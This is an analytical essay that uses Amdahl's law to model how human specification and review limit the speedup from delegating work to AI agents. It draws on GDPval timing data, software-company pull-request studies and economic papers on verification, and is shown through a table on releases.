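# Amdahl's law as an analogy for human checkpoints in AI-delegated work

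## Amdahl's law and its assumptions

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a process becomes when only part of it is improved. It is named after Gene Amdahl (1922–2015), an American computer designer, and is best known for its use with computers that have many processors, the components that carry out a program's instructions. Processors can share some of a program's work, but the rest has to be done in sequence. Adding processors therefore can't reduce the total running time below the time the sequential part takes.

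The arithmetic of Amdahl's law applies beyond computing, to any job that many workers share but cannot fully divide. People who delegate work to AI systems may face a version of this problem, because they can easily add more systems but cannot duplicate the person who instructs them and checks their output. That person may limit the gain as a program's sequential part does, depending on whether the formula's assumptions hold.

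### The formula

A job takes one processor ten hours. Nine of those hours go on calculations that do not depend on one another, so any number of processors can share them. The remaining hour goes on steps that each need the result of the step before. Ten processors finish the independent calculations in 0.9 hours, but the sequential steps still take an hour, so the whole job takes 1.9 hours. The speedup is the original time divided by the new time for the same work, here 10/1.9, or about 5.3. A hundred processors would finish in 1.09 hours, a speedup of 9.2. Even a million would need slightly more than an hour, so the speedup would stay slightly below 10.

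For the general case, set one processor's time for the whole job at 1, and let s stand for the serial fraction, the share of the original work that processors cannot divide among themselves. The divisible share is then 1 − s, and N processors finish it in (1 − s)/N. The serial share still takes s. Dividing the old time, 1, by the new time gives

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks toward zero, and the bottom of the fraction falls toward s without ever reaching it. The speedup therefore climbs toward 1/s, which is its ceiling. Here are the values for three serial fractions, to one decimal place:

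| Processors | s = 50% | s = 10% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91.0 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The first processors added bring most of the gain. With a serial fraction of 10%, nine processors already reach a speedup of 5, half the maximum of 10. In the ten-hour job, going from 10 processors to 100 saves about 49 minutes, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves only about five more. A very small serial fraction delays these diminishing returns but doesn't prevent them. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) gives the example of a program that is 99% divisible. Its speedup is 14 on 16 processors, which is close to ideal, but only 91 on 1,024 processors, less than a tenth of their number.

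Engineers also write the law in a form that covers any improvement, whether or not it involves more processors. Suppose a change makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The untouched share takes 1 − f, the improved share takes f/k, and so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Setting f = 1 − s and k = N gives the earlier formula, but k can also be the speedup from one better machine or a cleverer method. In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) gave the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Making that function infinitely fast makes the whole program no more than four times faster, because the other 25% takes as long as before.

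Shortening the sequential part can increase the speedup far more than adding processors. In the ten-hour job, doubling the processors from 100 to 200 raises the speedup from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the sequential hour with 100 processors raises it to nearly 17. Hill and Marty applied this to chip design in 2007. They modelled a chip with room for 256 small processors, running a program with a sequential fraction of 2.5%. If all the processors had to be the same size, the best design ran the program 51 times as fast as one small processor. A design that used part of the space for a single large processor to run the sequential work was 125 times as fast. Taken alone, the large processor was a poor use of space, since the model assumed that a processor with four times the space is only twice as fast. It was still worth including because the rest of the chip sits idle while the sequential part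 runs.

### The argument of 1967

Amdahl worked for IBM, where he had managed the architecture of the System/360, a family of computers that Hill (2019), in *Gene M. Amdahl*, described as revolutionary because they all ran the same software. In 1967 IBM asked him to speak at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. Amdahl (2007) recalled in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* that his task was to compare a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a machine that the computer architect Daniel Slotnick was proposing. In the Illiac IV, one unit would read the program and pass each instruction to many arithmetic units, which would carry it out simultaneously on different numbers.

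Amdahl (1967) opened the printed paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, by citing "prophets" who had maintained for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits. He based his case against them on the programs that computing centres actually ran, in which about 40% of the instructions went on what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. This housekeeping appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might cut it by a factor of two, but very probably not by a factor of three. From this he put the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate.

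Those numbers are effectively values of 1/s. Halving the 40% leaves 20%, which gives a ceiling of 5. Cutting it to a third leaves 13.3%, which gives a ceiling of 7.5, just beyond what he considered plausible. He concluded that effort on parallel speed "is wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size.

Besides housekeeping, Amdahl objected that the physical problems people wanted large computers for had irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and that effects spread through them at different speeds. An array of identical units working in lockstep suits a regular grid, and he estimated that real irregularities would slow such a machine by a factor of roughly three to ten. In his final comparison of three designs, he took as the probable case a program with 25% housekeeping, in which a further 10% of the problem's own operations had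 to run in sequence. That leaves about a third of the work serial, which limits the speedup to a factor of about 3.

The paper contains no equation, but Amdahl recalled working one out for the talk. It was (S + P)/(S + P/16), where S and P are the sequential and parallel percentages and 16 is the number of arithmetic units. Nobody in the audience challenged it, he wrote, though some thought him stingy for considering programs that were at most 50% parallel. (With 16 units, a program that is half parallel gets a speedup of 1.9.) He did not keep the figures. HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015) also places the formula on his slides, and says Willis Ware named it "Amdahl's law" when he reproduced it three years after the talk in a report for the research organisation RAND.

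These recollections differ on the details. Amdahl remembered an Illiac IV with 16 arithmetic units and a future goal of 256, HPCwire describes him arguing against 64 processors, and one of the machines in the printed comparison has 32. The difference hardly matters for his argument, because if a third of the work is serial, 16 units give a speedup of 2.7, 32 give 2.8 and 64 give 2.9.

The percentages are dated. They came from the programs and operating systems of the 1950s and 1960s, and Amdahl later insisted that he had meant the formula only as an upper limit for a machine with one instruction unit under the operating systems of its day. The algebra, however, holds for any job that meets its assumptions. In a new setting, the questions are always whether the job meets them and how large s is.

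### What the formula assumes

Five assumptions matter here: the total work stays the same, the serial part stays the same, the rest divides perfectly, coordination takes no time, and the job produces the same result as before.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed total amount of work, so a hundred processors run exactly the same job that one processor ran. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people almost never keep the job fixed outside academic research, because they use a bigger machine to tackle a bigger problem.

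The serial part is fixed in the sense that speeding up the other nine hours does not shorten its one hour. Amdahl still thought it could be reduced, and allowed that special-purpose machines might halve their housekeeping. Some years after the talk, he heard that someone at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, claimed to have disproved his law with a network of computers. Each computer had its own devices for loading data and delivering results, so the control and data movement that Amdahl had treated as sequential now went on in parallel. Amdahl answered only that the formula described the Illiac IV. That seems a fair reply, and the network did not refute the formula, since the change in organisation had simply made s smaller. A serial fraction measured under one way of organising a job does not indicate the ceiling under another, unless the reason the steps are sequential still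 holds after the reorganisation.

Perfect division means that the remaining work splits into N equal shares for any N, and that all the processors finish together. This would have been rare even in the Illiac IV. Sixteen units working in lockstep handle 16 numbers in one step, but 17 numbers take two steps, and 15 units are idle during the second. The speedup is then 8.5 instead of 16. Amdahl knew that his formula ignored this, and said the omission favoured the other side.

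Amdahl's law assumes that processors lose no time exchanging data, waiting for one another or competing for the same memory. In practice they lose some, and Amdahl estimated in 1967 that two processors sharing memory would do the work of 1.8.

Uneven shares and coordination can only slow a job down, so for a given job with a given serial part, the formula gives an upper bound that real machines fall short of. But breaking the assumptions about fixed work can move the result in either direction. If the divisible work grows while the serial part stays the same, the serial share falls and the speedup on the larger job can exceed the old limit. The limit also rises if the serial part shrinks, and falls if the serial part grows as processors are added. To argue that a process "obeys Amdahl's law", one therefore has to show that there is a bottleneck and give some reason to think that the bottleneck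 and the job will both stay the same size.

Speedup compares the time two methods take to do the same work, so both must produce the same result. This requirement is easy to overlook because computing usually meets it without effort. A column of figures has the same total (rounding aside) whether one processor adds it up or a hundred do. But cutting ten hours to one is not a speedup of 10 if the faster method gives a worse answer or answers a slightly different question. When it is unclear whether the faster result can replace the slower one, somebody has to check, and the time spent checking must be included in the total time.

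### Agents and delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. It is usually built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Software lets the model take actions, such as opening a file, searching the web or running code, and returns the result of each action to the model, which then picks the next one. To delegate a task, a person writes down the goal, the material to use and perhaps some limits. The agent works for minutes or hours and hands back a result, such as a repaired program or a summary of fifty documents. The person reads or tests the result, then accepts it, corrects it by hand, or returns it to the agent with further instructions. The agent may also stop partway to ask for a decision or permission. A human checkpoint is any point at which delegated work waits for a person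 to specify, check or approve something.

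## Human specification and checking as the serial part

Suppose a person has to compare forty supplier contracts with a new regulation and list every conflict. Doing it alone would take 480 minutes. Instead, the person spends 30 minutes writing down what counts as a conflict and how the list should look, then delegates the work to an agent. The agent works through the contracts in 120 minutes, and the person takes 45 minutes to judge whether the list is good enough to use.

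More agents can shorten the 120 minutes of agent work, because each can take some of the contracts, but not the 75 minutes the person spends on specification and checking. In the analogy with Amdahl's law, the agents are therefore the processors, their work is the divisible part, and specification and checking are the serial part.

In symbols, let T be the solo time, which the person would need without AI. Specification time is u, checking time is c, and together they make up the human time, h = u + c. The run time a is what one agent needs for the task. If the agents start only when the specification is complete, and the person starts checking only when all of them have finished, N agents bring the elapsed time on the clock to h + a/N. The speedup is then

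elapsed speedup = T / (h + a/N)

and its ceiling is T/h, here 480/75 = 6.4.

| Agents | Elapsed time (minutes) | Elapsed speedup | Speedup in the person's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 135 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 105 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 87 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 76 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

The last column stays constant because the person works 75 minutes whether one agent runs or a hundred. Someone with other things to do during the wait gets the full factor of 6.4 from the first agent, and further agents only make the result arrive sooner. The claim that "more agents bring less and less" is therefore about elapsed time, since agents after the first save the person no working time on a single task.

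### Who has drawn the analogy

Software developers were using the comparison by April 2025, when the blog post *Amdahl's Law and the Myth of 10x Developers in the AI Age* used it to argue against the hope that coding agents would make programmers ten times as productive. That September, *The 2X Ceiling*, an episode of the podcast 52 Weeks of Cloud, put the maximum gain at a factor of two, with the slogan "You can't parallelize trust". That limit assumes that human review takes half as long as the whole job used to, which may be true of some jobs but is not part of Amdahl's law.

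Most uses in 2026 also come from programming and usually offer practical advice. Electric's *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (2026), on a software company's blog, sets out the formula and quotes Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, who had cut back on running agents in parallel because "it's only so much my mind can review!" In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) told developers that starting an agent takes a sentence of typing, but all the judgement needed to merge its code passes through one serial processor, the developer. He advised them to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which he put in the low single digits for most people. He also recommended reviewing several results in one sitting, because it takes minutes to remember what each one was about after a break. Osmani based this advice on experience and gave no measurements.

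Writers disagree about which human activity is the serial part. For Osmani and Electric, it is mainly review. On Amazing CTO, a site for engineering managers, a programmer reports getting from idea to code two or three times as fast with the AI code editor Cursor, after which the limit was deciding what to build. Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) identifies the serial part as coordination, the continual effort of keeping several agents' work consistent. It predicts that people will keep adding agents until coordination becomes the bottleneck, and doubts that agents will take it over soon.

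Companies have also applied the law to whole organisations. Atlassian's *How Amdahl's law still applies to modern day AI inefficiencies* puts reviews, decisions and sign-offs in the part that AI has not sped up. Atlassian sells teamwork software, so this diagnosis suits its business. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the law to explain why faster coding does not necessarily speed up AI development equally. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it thought this figure overstated the productivity gain. It also reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reported the same shift from writing to reviewing in a team at Google. These first-hand accounts are good evidence that queues form at review, but they don't measure the serial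 fraction.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post, tries to estimate that fraction by applying the formula in reverse to a study of programmers using AI tools. The study measured commits, which are saved changes to the code, and finished releases. With tools that complete lines as the programmer types, commits rose 36% and releases 10%. With agents that work alongside the programmer, commits roughly doubled and releases rose 20%. If Amdahl's law links the two figures, AI sped up only about a third of the work, and even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about half. The post attributes the rest of the work to human review, but there are other possible explanations for the gap between commits and releases that can't be ruled out from these figures. The extra commits may have been smaller or less useful, or the releases may have followed a fixed schedule.

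Other researchers apply the law to agents without a person in the formula. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), the serial part consists of steps that depend on earlier steps. The experiment timed teams of different sizes, with each language model assigned its share of the job in advance. Teams gained the most speed on jobs with independent parts and almost none on highly serial jobs. Even on the independent parts, they fell significantly short of Amdahl's bound. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for such losses by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency E below 1. If E were 0.8, four agents would do the work of 3.2, and the contracts would take 112.5 minutes instead of 105. The speedup would drop from 4.6 to 4.3, but the ceiling would stay at 6.4 because it depends on the person's time.

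None of these writers rejects the analogy outright, but *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the most explicit warning about it. In its example, a project spends 20% of its time producing candidate designs, so making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. The paper limits this arithmetic to rebutting claims that treat the speedup of one stage as the speedup of the whole project. Real projects do not run as a single sequence of steps, and their duration depends on which steps wait for which and on when people and tools are free. If agents also speed up specification or verification, the share that the formula treats as fixed changes. The formula can also overestimate the speedup, because producing a design faster saves no time if the design was already waiting for a scheduled review.

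### Work that delegation adds

In Amdahl's law, the serial part belongs to the original job, so under the law's assumptions adding processors never makes the job slower. But specifying and checking are largely new work. A person who goes through the contracts alone also has to decide what counts as a conflict, but can settle doubtful cases as they come up and needn't write the decision down for an outsider. Checking somebody else's list means going back to passages the person would otherwise have read only once. So the parts of the delegated job don't add up to the original one, and the person's 75 minutes and the agent's 120 make 195 minutes, not 480.

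The ceiling of 6.4 therefore combines two gains. Replacing the old method with one agent cuts the time from 480 minutes to 195, a factor of 2.5, and Amdahl's law does not determine the size of that factor. The law does apply to the step from one agent to many. The delegated job has a serial fraction of 75/195, or 38%, so someone already using one agent can speed it up by a factor of at most 2.6 by adding more.

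The change of method can also lose time. If the person could have compared the contracts alone in an hour, but still needed 75 minutes to specify and check, T/h would be 0.8, and no number of agents would make delegation faster. In computing, the formula predicts such a loss only when it includes communication. Aalto University's course page *Scalability Fundamentals* gives the example of ten processors sharing a job that is 95% serial. Amdahl's law predicts a slight gain, but with a 5% communication overhead the speedup is 0.72, so the ten processors take longer than one.

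Liang (2026) develops the most detailed version of the analogy in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which models a task as a series of small decisions. Some decisions are "novel", meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify them. The person also spends time checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces. Liang calls the model structurally identical to Amdahl's law, with the novel share of decisions as the serial fraction.

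On that reading, a task with 30% novel decisions should have a speedup ceiling of 1/0.3, or 3.3. But in Liang's simulation of such a task, human effort averaged 0.84 units per decision, compared with 1 unit without an agent, a speedup of only 1.2. Most of the difference comes from correction, since the simulated agent gets 70% of novel decisions wrong and each error takes the person two units of effort to correct. With 80% novel decisions, human effort rose to 1.99 units, about twice the effort of working alone. Liang chose these parameters and did not measure them, so the results show only that the share of the work a person must specify can be a poor guide to the human time.

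Liang cites a randomised trial as empirical evidence of such losses. In the trial, run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. Liang attributes the slowdown to the time needed to specify and verify unfamiliar work. That explanation is consistent with the result, but we can't tell from the slowdown alone where the time went.

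Organisations are closer to Amdahl's original case in one respect, because colleagues' review of one another's code was already part of the process before they had agents. But the amount of review does not stay fixed when engineers merge several times as much code. The formula with a constant serial part then describes the old volume of work, and is little help in estimating how long reviewers will need for the new one.

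### When the result fails the check

So far every list has been good enough to use. Let the acceptance rate p be the share of results that pass the person's check, and suppose the person redoes each rejected task by hand. The person always spends h on specifying and checking, and with probability 1 − p spends the full solo time T as well. On average that makes

expected human time = h + (1 − p)T

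At an acceptance rate of 80%, the person spends an average of 75 + 0.2 × 480 = 171 minutes on the contracts. The speedup in working time falls from 6.4 to 2.8.

| Acceptance rate | Expected human time (minutes) | Speedup in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 99 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 123 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 171 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 315 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 507 | 0.9 |

Dividing T by this expected time gives 1/(h/T + 1 − p), so the rejection rate adds to the human share of the original time. In the example, 16% for specifying and checking plus 20% for rejected work makes 36%. Raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 90% saves the person 48 minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes if checking took no time at all.

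Delegation saves working time only if h + (1 − p)T is less than T, which simplifies to p > h/T. For the contracts, that threshold is only 16%. An agent that fails four times out of five would still save the person a little time on average, because each success saves 480 minutes of work and each attempt takes 75 minutes of the person's time. The threshold rises quickly as tasks get shorter. If a task that takes 100 minutes to do alone still needed 75 minutes of human time when delegated, the agent would have to succeed more than 75% of the time.

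Extra agents help less when results fail, because agents can divide their own 120 minutes of work but the person has to do the repairs. With four agents and an acceptance rate of 80%, repairs average 96 minutes, so the average elapsed time is 105 + 96 = 201 minutes and the elapsed speedup falls from 4.6 to 2.4.

It is pessimistic to assume that the person redoes all rejected work by hand. If a rejected list needs only an hour of correction, the average human time at 80% acceptance is 87 minutes, and the speedup recovers to 5.5. The person can also send the task back to the agent until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt takes the full 75 minutes of human time and has an independent 80% chance of success, the person spends 94 minutes on average, a speedup of 5.1. Independence is doubtful, though, because an agent that misreads a clause once may well misread it again, while good comments from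 the person make the next attempt more likely to pass.

The formula can overstate the speedup because it assumes that the check is perfect. When a bad list passes, it still counts as a success, although the person does not have the result that 480 minutes of solo work would have produced. A hasty check can therefore increase the measured speedup, by shortening c and raising p, while making the outcome worse. Acceptance rates also tend to fall as tasks get larger, so p and T are not independent.

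### Review and repair in GDPval

OpenAI made a calculation of this kind with measured times in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

The time analysis uses averages over that subset. Professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task, by their own estimates, which other experts then validated. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, taken from software that recorded how long graders spent the first time they graded a task. The paper counts a model's work as successful only if graders rated it better than the professional's. With this win rate as p, the review time as c and the model's run time as a, the expected time for one attempt followed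 by repair is

a + c + (1 − p)T

Unlike the contracts formula, this one includes the model's running time, which makes little difference when a run takes a few minutes. The paper also calculated what happens if the professional asks for a new version after every failure. The table gives the resulting speedups over a professional working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Run time only | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
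|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its work in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as a professional. After review and repair, the advantage shrank to 12%, or to 39% with repeated attempts. The break-even rule explains the pattern in the table. Review takes 109/404, or 27%, of the solo time, so a model needs a win rate slightly above 27% to save any time. GPT-4o was far below that and slowed the professional down, and a second attempt slowed the work further. o4-mini was just above it and roughly broke even. The fastest model had the worst result, which is unsurprising because run time is such a small share of the total.

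The numbers probably understate how often work would be accepted. Work that is slightly worse than a professional's can still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If only those needed redoing, at most 18% of all GPT-5's results would fail, and the speedup for one attempt would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. The acceptance standard therefore matters more here than the difference between any two of the newer models in the table.

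The estimates are too favourable for two reasons. First, they leave out specification time. The models received full and precise instructions that took someone time to write, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. Second, the calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average solo time. Models failed more often on the longer tasks, so the true average repair time must be higher than that product. The review time might be off in either direction. Graders were comparing several pieces of work and seeing the task for the first time, which is slower than checking one result in a familiar job, but they weren't responsible for the consequences, which may have made them faster.

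The time analysis covers only four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, because Patwardhan and colleagues had no run-time or cost estimates for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models they also graded. If a better model had GPT-5's run time and review time stayed the same, the formula would give a speedup for one attempt of 2.1 at a win rate of 80% and 3.6 at a win rate of 100%. An instant and flawless model would reach 404/109, or 3.7, and any larger gain would require faster review.

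### Verification as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. As the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

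In their model, a task contributes to productive output only if automating it costs less than a worker's wage and verifying it costs less than the available budget. Other tasks consume resources and produce results that look right but may be wrong. The researchers distinguish this limit from a lack of understanding, since a manager who can judge one agent's work well still lacks the hours to judge the work of a hundred. Wu presented the argument in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* at a California state senator's public meeting on the future of work in July 2026.

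Restrepo argued in a 2025 economic model that once AI can do every task essential to growth, the economy can grow in line with computing power without people. Catalini and colleagues reply that even if AI automates 99% of execution, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight prevents runaway growth. Amdahl's law supports a weaker conclusion. If 1% of a fixed job is serial, the job can still be sped up by up to a hundredfold, so the acceleration is limited but can be enormous.

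The paper's equations do not by themselves impose the limit described in its summary, which calls economic value "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". The model combines human steering and verification with measurable work in a Cobb–Douglas formula, in which more of one input can always partly make up for a shortage of the other. If both inputs carry equal weight and human capacity stays constant, a hundredfold increase in verified agent work raises effective labour tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it a hundredfold. The returns diminish, but there is no ceiling unless verified agent work stops growing, which requires each additional piece of it to take some human time. The Amdahl analogy also depends on this premise, which the equations do not establish.

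The paper's measure of verification cost also makes it hard to read the paper as Amdahl's law for the economy. The measure rises with the time it takes for an outcome to become known, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment, on the grounds that the verifier remains liable throughout. Liability is a real cost, but it isn't working time. An investor can wait for a hundred outcomes at once, so a task can have a very high verification cost by this measure while taking up few of the verifier's hours.

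The claim that verification will stay human is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns a requirement into an automatic test. Human verification is then whatever checking nobody has yet automated, so only people can do it. The size of the bottleneck depends on how fast that remainder shrinks. Catalini and colleagues expect it to keep shrinking, partly because experts who check AI work produce the data for automating the next round of checks. They also expect the supply of experts to fall, because beginners lose the routine work they used to learn from. The first effect would shorten the serial part and the second would lengthen it, but their model contains no estimates that would settle which is larger.

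A firm can also use work that nobody has checked, whereas a program can't skip its sequential steps and still produce its answer. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use unchecked work, since they gain the output while others bear much of the risk. Human checking limits speed only where somebody insists on it, either through liability rules or professional standards or because mistakes are expensive.

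Or firms may replace the human check. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) contrasts a future in which verification becomes a recognised human profession with one in which AI systems check one another and people see only uncertain or high-stakes cases. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes one early example of the second, a system that looks for errors in mathematical solutions, confirms them in a separate step, and filters out invalid solutions before they reach an expert.

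Catalini and colleagues accept that some results are easy to verify and that sampling will replace exhaustive review, but they warn against using AI to check AI. If the checker and the agent have the same blind spots, the checker will approve the very errors it needs to catch. Evidence from Anthropic on this risk is mildly encouraging. In a retrospective test, an automated review by its model Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and human engineers had missed all of those bugs. The test does not show how many errors Claude would miss that people catch, which a firm would need to know before removing the human reviewer.

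## Measurements of the human share

GDPval used software to time the human check, but few studies of AI at work measure that time. Most count how much people finish before and after they start using AI tools. Amdahl's law, solved for the serial fraction, converts those counts into an upper limit on the share of the old working time that people still need to spend.

### From a speedup to a share

Suppose a team used to finish ten reports a month. With agents it finishes 25 in the same working hours, a speedup of 2.5. Each report now takes 40% of the time it used to, and everything people still do for a report has to fit into that 40%. In general, if S is the measured speedup, the human time h and the solo time T satisfy

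h/T ≤ 1/S

This is only an upper limit. The team's human share could be 40% if people are busy the whole time, or 5% if they mostly wait for slow agents. Small speedups are even less informative, since a speedup of 1.1 times is compatible with any human share up to 91%.

The limit holds only if S is based on finished work of the same quality. If ten of the 25 reports need redoing, the team has finished only 15, so the speedup is 1.5 and the limit rises to 67%. Working hours also have to stay the same, because a team that produces more by working longer has saved less time per report.

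Computer engineers can calculate the serial fraction itself, because they know how many processors they used. Rearranging Amdahl's formula gives

s = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The Karp–Flatt metric, which Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed in 1990, gives a serial fraction of 10% for a job that runs 5.26 times as fast on ten processors. Engineers calculate this fraction for several different numbers of processors. If it stays constant, sequential steps explain the lost speed. If it rises as processors are added, they are probably losing time to coordination.

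With delegated work, nobody knows N. It isn't the number of agents somebody has running, because the formula needs the factor by which those agents speed up the work they take over. That depends on how fast one agent is compared with the person, how many run at once and how many attempts fail. The same four agents might be worth forty people on routine code and less than one on an obscure bug. For a speedup of 2, the choice of N decides the answer:

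| Assumed N | Serial fraction if S = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 49% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

So without a credible value for N, a measured speedup supports only the upper limit.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests an active developer opened each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

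A speedup of 2.09 limits the human share to 48%. Other ways of counting the same company's output give different limits.

| What is compared | Factor | Limit on the human share |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 | 48% |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.8 | 56% |
| Pull requests, estimated effect of AI | 1.46 | 68% |
| Lines of code changed per developer | 2.4 | 42% |

A daily count can rise because developers work longer. They were active on about one more day a month than before, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

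The factor of 1.46 is the researchers' estimate of AI's own effect. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to correct for changes that affected everyone. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

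Counting lines of code gives a lower limit on the human share because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Counting pull requests understates the speedup if the larger ones contain more useful work, but counting lines overstates it if AI just writes longer code for the same purpose.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, while the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Programmers who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but also about as many extra new features, which suggests that they were busier more than that their code was worse. None of these quality measures would reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

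A fairly stable merge rate is weak evidence anyway, because the way pull requests were reviewed had changed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a review with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

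The company had therefore shortened the serial part by removing some of the human checking, and the 48% limit applies only to the remaining work. Suppose human work originally took 60% of the time, and a third of that work was review. Dropping the review would cut human work to 40% of the original time, which allows a speedup of up to 2.5. The company could then have reached 2.09 even though the original human share was well above 48%.

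Human review was clearly slow where it continued. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the merge, although the coding before that took slightly less time. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them received no human comment. This is good evidence that review had become a bottleneck, but most of those hours were presumably spent waiting, so they don't measure how long a reviewer worked on each change.

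Spending on AI is the data's closest measure of the number of agents. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. That looks like the diminishing return in Amdahl's law. But spending is a poor proxy for the number of agents, because part of the increase replaced spending on the AI code editor Cursor, which the company dropped, and extra spending can also go to longer or failed runs.

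The human share also varies within the company. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects.

Human review has also become less common in some open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a minority of prolific users may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate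 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but about 9% more human comments. Checking time per reviewed change can therefore rise while the average across all changes falls, because more changes skip review.

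### From code to releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the working paper behind the figures in the blog post of the same name, Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers, from lines of code to finished releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

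| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

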